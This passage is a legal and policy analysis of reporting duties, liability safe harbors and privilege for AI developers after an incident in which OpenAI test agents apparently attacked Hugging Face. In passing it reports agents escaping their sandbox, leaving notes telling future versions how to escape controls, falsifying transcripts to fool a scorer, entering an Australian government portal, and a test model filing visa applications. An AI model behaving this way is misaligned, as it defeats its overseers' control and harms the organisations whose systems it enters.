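The FTC has opened an industry-wide investigation, which Myrow says could take years. She says it began after the Hugging Face attack, whereas Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its role. The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A developer could face a deception claim if it publicly promises strict isolation for its tests while its engineers tell rivals that the isolation often fails. An industry-wide investigation also makes it easier for officials to compare companies' documents. If one developer sent another a warning, the agency could ask both for their copies.

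Fifteen states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack. According to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*, their letter focused on OpenAI's decision to run the test without its usual filters against dangerous hacking. OpenAI itself had disclosed that the filters were missing. The letter also cited a Reuters report that the agent had left notes telling future versions how to escape the company's controls. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) describes the event as the "release" of an experimental model, although OpenAI was running an internal test. Readers outside the field can easily misunderstand a technical account, which gives lawyers another reason to worry about who will see it.

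A few days before California filed its case, Public Citizen and other non-profit organisations also sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, asking for a halt to further AI development. As co-defendants, the four competitors may have a shared legal interest that lets their lawyers exchange some privileged documents. That would help their defence, but it would not necessarily let their engineers read the documents.

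### Reporting duties that sharing can trigger

Telling a rival about an incident may start a legal deadline for the company that sends the message. Many reporting periods run from the day a company discovers an incident, and a dated message describing the incident is good evidence that the company had discovered it by then. The recipient may also acquire a duty to report. If the warning leads it to search its logs and it finds a similar escape of its own, the reporting period for that incident begins.

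California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
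- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

GovAI notes that California officials considered the Hugging Face incident below the reporting threshold, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reaches the same conclusion. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out most of the categories of reportable incident. The deception category is more debatable, since some of the agents had falsified their transcripts to fool a scorer, but OpenAI could answer that this did not materially raise the risk of a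 catastrophe. California was therefore able to sue over an incident that, in its officials' view, OpenAI had no duty to report.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which helps companies comply, sets deadlines for the initial report that range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. But GovAI points out that the EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

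In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force made a much broader demand after Anthropic disclosed that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications on the State Department's website, 19 in August and one in May. The department processed none of them. The Force said companies must report incidents to the government immediately, repair the damage, and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* stresses that the statement did not explain how officials would check compliance or punish violations.

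The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force had warned that delayed notification "will not be tolerated", but a task force's statement is not law, and the Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on October 15 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). One of the leaders, Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Two days after the meeting, Jay Clayton, who heads the Force, said that it was considering mandatory reporting and that a developer is responsible if its AI product hacks a website (MeriTalk, 2026, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*).

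NIST, the NSA and CISA published milder, voluntary practices the day after that first meeting. Besides the reports to NIST and the NSA described earlier, the agencies ask companies to tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA. Following their advice on preserving evidence would create more material for discovery. Ignoring it is also risky, because plaintiffs can cite voluntary guidance as a sign of what a careful company would have done.

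| Source of the duty | What it covers | Deadline | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and some deception by models | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Law, with a voluntary code |
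| Super Intelligence Force | Security incidents of any size | Immediately | No stated penalty |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Control incidents and near misses | As early as feasible for public details | Voluntary |

None of these requires a developer to tell its rivals about an incident. A company with limited staff will naturally deal with the authorities first, and its lawyers may want to settle the wording of the official report before engineers talk to a competitor.

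### Early notice and full analysis

The Australian case in the California suit shows why it is difficult to decide when to give notice. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for health statistics. Descriptions of what it reached differ. Myrow mentions the statistics portal, IBTimes UK refers to non-public data on government websites, and Bonta's office describes government databases with sensitive health information. Statistics about how many people used a service are much less sensitive than an individual's Medicare record. A government that receives notice needs to know which kind of data the agent saw, and finding out may take weeks of work on the logs.

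The portal's operator still needs the notice before the developer finishes investigating the cause, so that it can close the entry point, replace credentials and preserve logs it might otherwise delete on schedule. OpenAI and other developers often disclosed breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Some of that delay may come from slow detection. But once a company knows that its agent has entered somebody else's system, the need to finish explaining the cause is a poor reason to wait.

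Lawyers fear early notices because first impressions are often wrong. OpenAI said in July that it had found no other activity as severe as the attack on Hugging Face, and it still maintains this. California disputes the claim, citing the Australian incident as a counterexample. The company would have been easier to defend if it had said only what it had searched and what it had yet to search.

The EU code deals with the problem by splitting the report into stages. The initial report contains the basic facts, updates follow at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and the final report is due within 60 days of resolution. A pool of developers could do the same. On the first day, a developer would send the affected organisation the time of access, the accounts and addresses involved, and a list of what the developer does not yet know. It would send its rivals a shorter warning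 without the victim's name, with advice on what to check in their own tests. It would send an explanation once engineers had tested it. A law that encourages this would need to protect developers who make honest mistakes in the early notice, but not those who fail to correct them.

### The November offer of limited liability

Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that in November task force officials urged government agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, with a possible extension, to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. According to Bloomberg's source, an unnamed administration official, the task force officials thought that existing enforcement standards might be out of date and could discourage companies from sharing important information.

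Reuters' account of the same meeting, carried by CNA, links legal protection to operators of critical infrastructure, not to AI developers. The two accounts may describe different parts of the meeting. Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump* (2026) adds that the government did not clarify whether the protection would replace or extend the 2015 Act, or whether reporting would be voluntary.

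The administration does not appear to have published the proposal's text. Bloomberg describes it as a recommendation to federal agencies, so it binds no company, and agencies could presumably decline to follow it. It could not prevent California from suing or a hospital from claiming damages, because a federal agency's promise of leniency does not bind states or private plaintiffs. Nothing in the reports suggests that it covers what a developer tells its rivals. A company would be unwise to rely on the proposal for protection when sharing a root-cause analysis.

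The Force also has conflicting roles. A developer that reports to it is reporting to a body led partly by Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, an agency investigating the industry. Another of its leaders, Scott Kupor, said in October that the Force would work with the Justice Department, the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission to enforce existing law, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*. Aviation avoids this conflict by sending pilots' reports to NASA instead of the regulator.

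### Arguments over safe harbors

Supporters of a safe harbor argue that companies will not describe their failures candidly if doing so makes them easier to sue. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, credits the 2015 Act's liability and antitrust protections with giving companies the confidence to share information about threats. The Act's lapse in autumn 2025 provides a rough test of this argument. Errol Weiss, the security chief of Health-ISAC, told Infosecurity Magazine (*CISA 2015 Receives Extension, Offering Brief Relief for Cyber Information Sharing*, 2025) that the lapse had almost no effect on sharing among the center's members, but that organisations became less willing to share with the federal government.

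This is weak evidence that legal protection matters more for sharing with officials than with trusted peers. The lapse was short, members may have expected Congress to renew the Act, and Weiss said federal staff cuts had also damaged relationships. Hospitals were mostly sharing information about attackers, and would probably be more cautious about sharing accounts of their own mistakes.

GovAI's brief of September 2026, by Zaheed Kara, recommends piloting safe harbors that reward candid, early reporting, and combines them with new duties. Mandatory reporting would extend to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, and sufficiently serious cases would require an independent investigation. Governments would specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer. Developers would have to plan repairs, and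 checks would confirm that they made them and that the lessons reached the rest of the industry.

The combination makes sense because each part limits the abuse of another. A safe harbor without a duty to investigate could let a company report an incident in two vague sentences and claim protection. A duty to report near misses without a safe harbor would give regulators a list of possible violations, and companies would respond by defining near misses as narrowly as possible. Pilots would also produce evidence, since a government could compare how quickly companies reported before and during the pilot, how complete their explanations were, and whether other developers changed anything as a result.

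The strongest criticism of safe harbors concerns people outside the industry. Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, argue that people injured by AI products should be able to sue, as they can in other industries. They were criticising the lack of AI liability laws, not safe harbors in particular, but a broad safe harbor would move the law further from that goal. They also note that SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed liability only for mass casualties or damage of more than $500 million. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in OpenAI's decision to test its agents without filters, and it would be hard to justify a rule that stopped Hugging Face from recovering its costs because OpenAI had promptly reported the incident to somebody else.

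Liability also gives companies a reason to prevent incidents. If prompt reporting cancelled every penalty, a developer might find it cheaper to report escapes than to isolate its tests properly. Some safe harbors avoid this by rewarding precautions. Several states limit certain claims against companies that already had a recognised cybersecurity programme when an attack occurred. Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026) explains that these laws can block punitive damages or class actions, but leave regulatory enforcement, contract claims and the duty to notify people of a breach in place. A similar law for AI could protect only developers that followed the federal practices before the incident and reported it promptly afterwards.

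### Protecting the analysis but not the facts

Lawmakers could also protect the analysis while leaving the underlying facts open to courts and regulators. Attorney-client privilege already works this way. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company can refuse to reveal what its employees told its lawyers about an event, but an employee who knows what happened must still answer questions about it.

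Since 2005, American law has let a hospital keep its analysis of a medical error out of most lawsuits if it sends the analysis to a registered patient safety organisation. These organisations collect analyses from many hospitals, including competitors, and look for common causes. The protection doesn't cover the patient's medical record, so an injured patient can still give the record to an expert and sue. Hospitals and patients still dispute what the protection covers. In 2014, Kentucky's highest court ruled that a hospital could not use it to withhold incident information that state rules already required the hospital to keep, but the court softened this position two years later.

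Congress made a similar distinction in a 2022 law on cyber incidents (text on GovInfo). Critical infrastructure companies must report serious attacks to CISA. Plaintiffs cannot obtain or use those reports, or any document that a company created solely to prepare them, but they can still obtain other records. Neither this law nor the hospital law covers an analysis that one AI developer sends to another, but a new law could borrow the wording of both.

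In the earlier example, a plaintiff with the logs and an expert would have a 50% chance of winning, and the developer's own analysis would raise that to 70%. A law that protected only the analysis would remove the extra $4 million in expected damages that discourages the developer from writing and sharing it, and the plaintiff would still have a 50% chance. If the law also kept the logs from the plaintiff and the chance fell to 10%, the developer would save a further $8 million in expected damages, mostly at the expense of people its agent had harmed. The extra protection would do little to make the analysis more candid.

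AI incidents fit this model less well than medical ones. A medical record is fairly standard, and any qualified doctor can read it. The METR and Redwood team needed AI models to get through its transcripts of the July attack. A small company whose systems an agent had damaged would struggle to do the same, so it could have a right to see the facts but be unable to use them. The law would need to require a minimum record that agents cannot alter, and to give injured parties access to tools or experts that can search it. GovAI's proposal that governments specify which data developers must preserve would be a necessary first step.

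Companies would also be tempted to put awkward facts only in the protected document. A sensible rule would deny protection to anything that existed before the analysis began, anything another law requires the company to record, and any fact that appears nowhere else. It should also deny protection when a company's public statements contradict what it tells its rivals. A judge could privately compare the public statement with the protected document and release the relevant passage if the statement was false.

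In the case of OpenAI's alert of June 27, for example, a plaintiff could obtain the alert, the server logs, the advice that the run did not need to stop and the times when each person read the messages. Witnesses would have to answer questions about what they knew. The engineers' later explanation of why the agents cooperated, and their judgement of which safeguard should have stopped them, would be protected even after OpenAI sent them to Anthropic or Google. California could still have brought its suit, and OpenAI would still have had to answer truthfully when the attorney general asked how often it had lost control of its agents.
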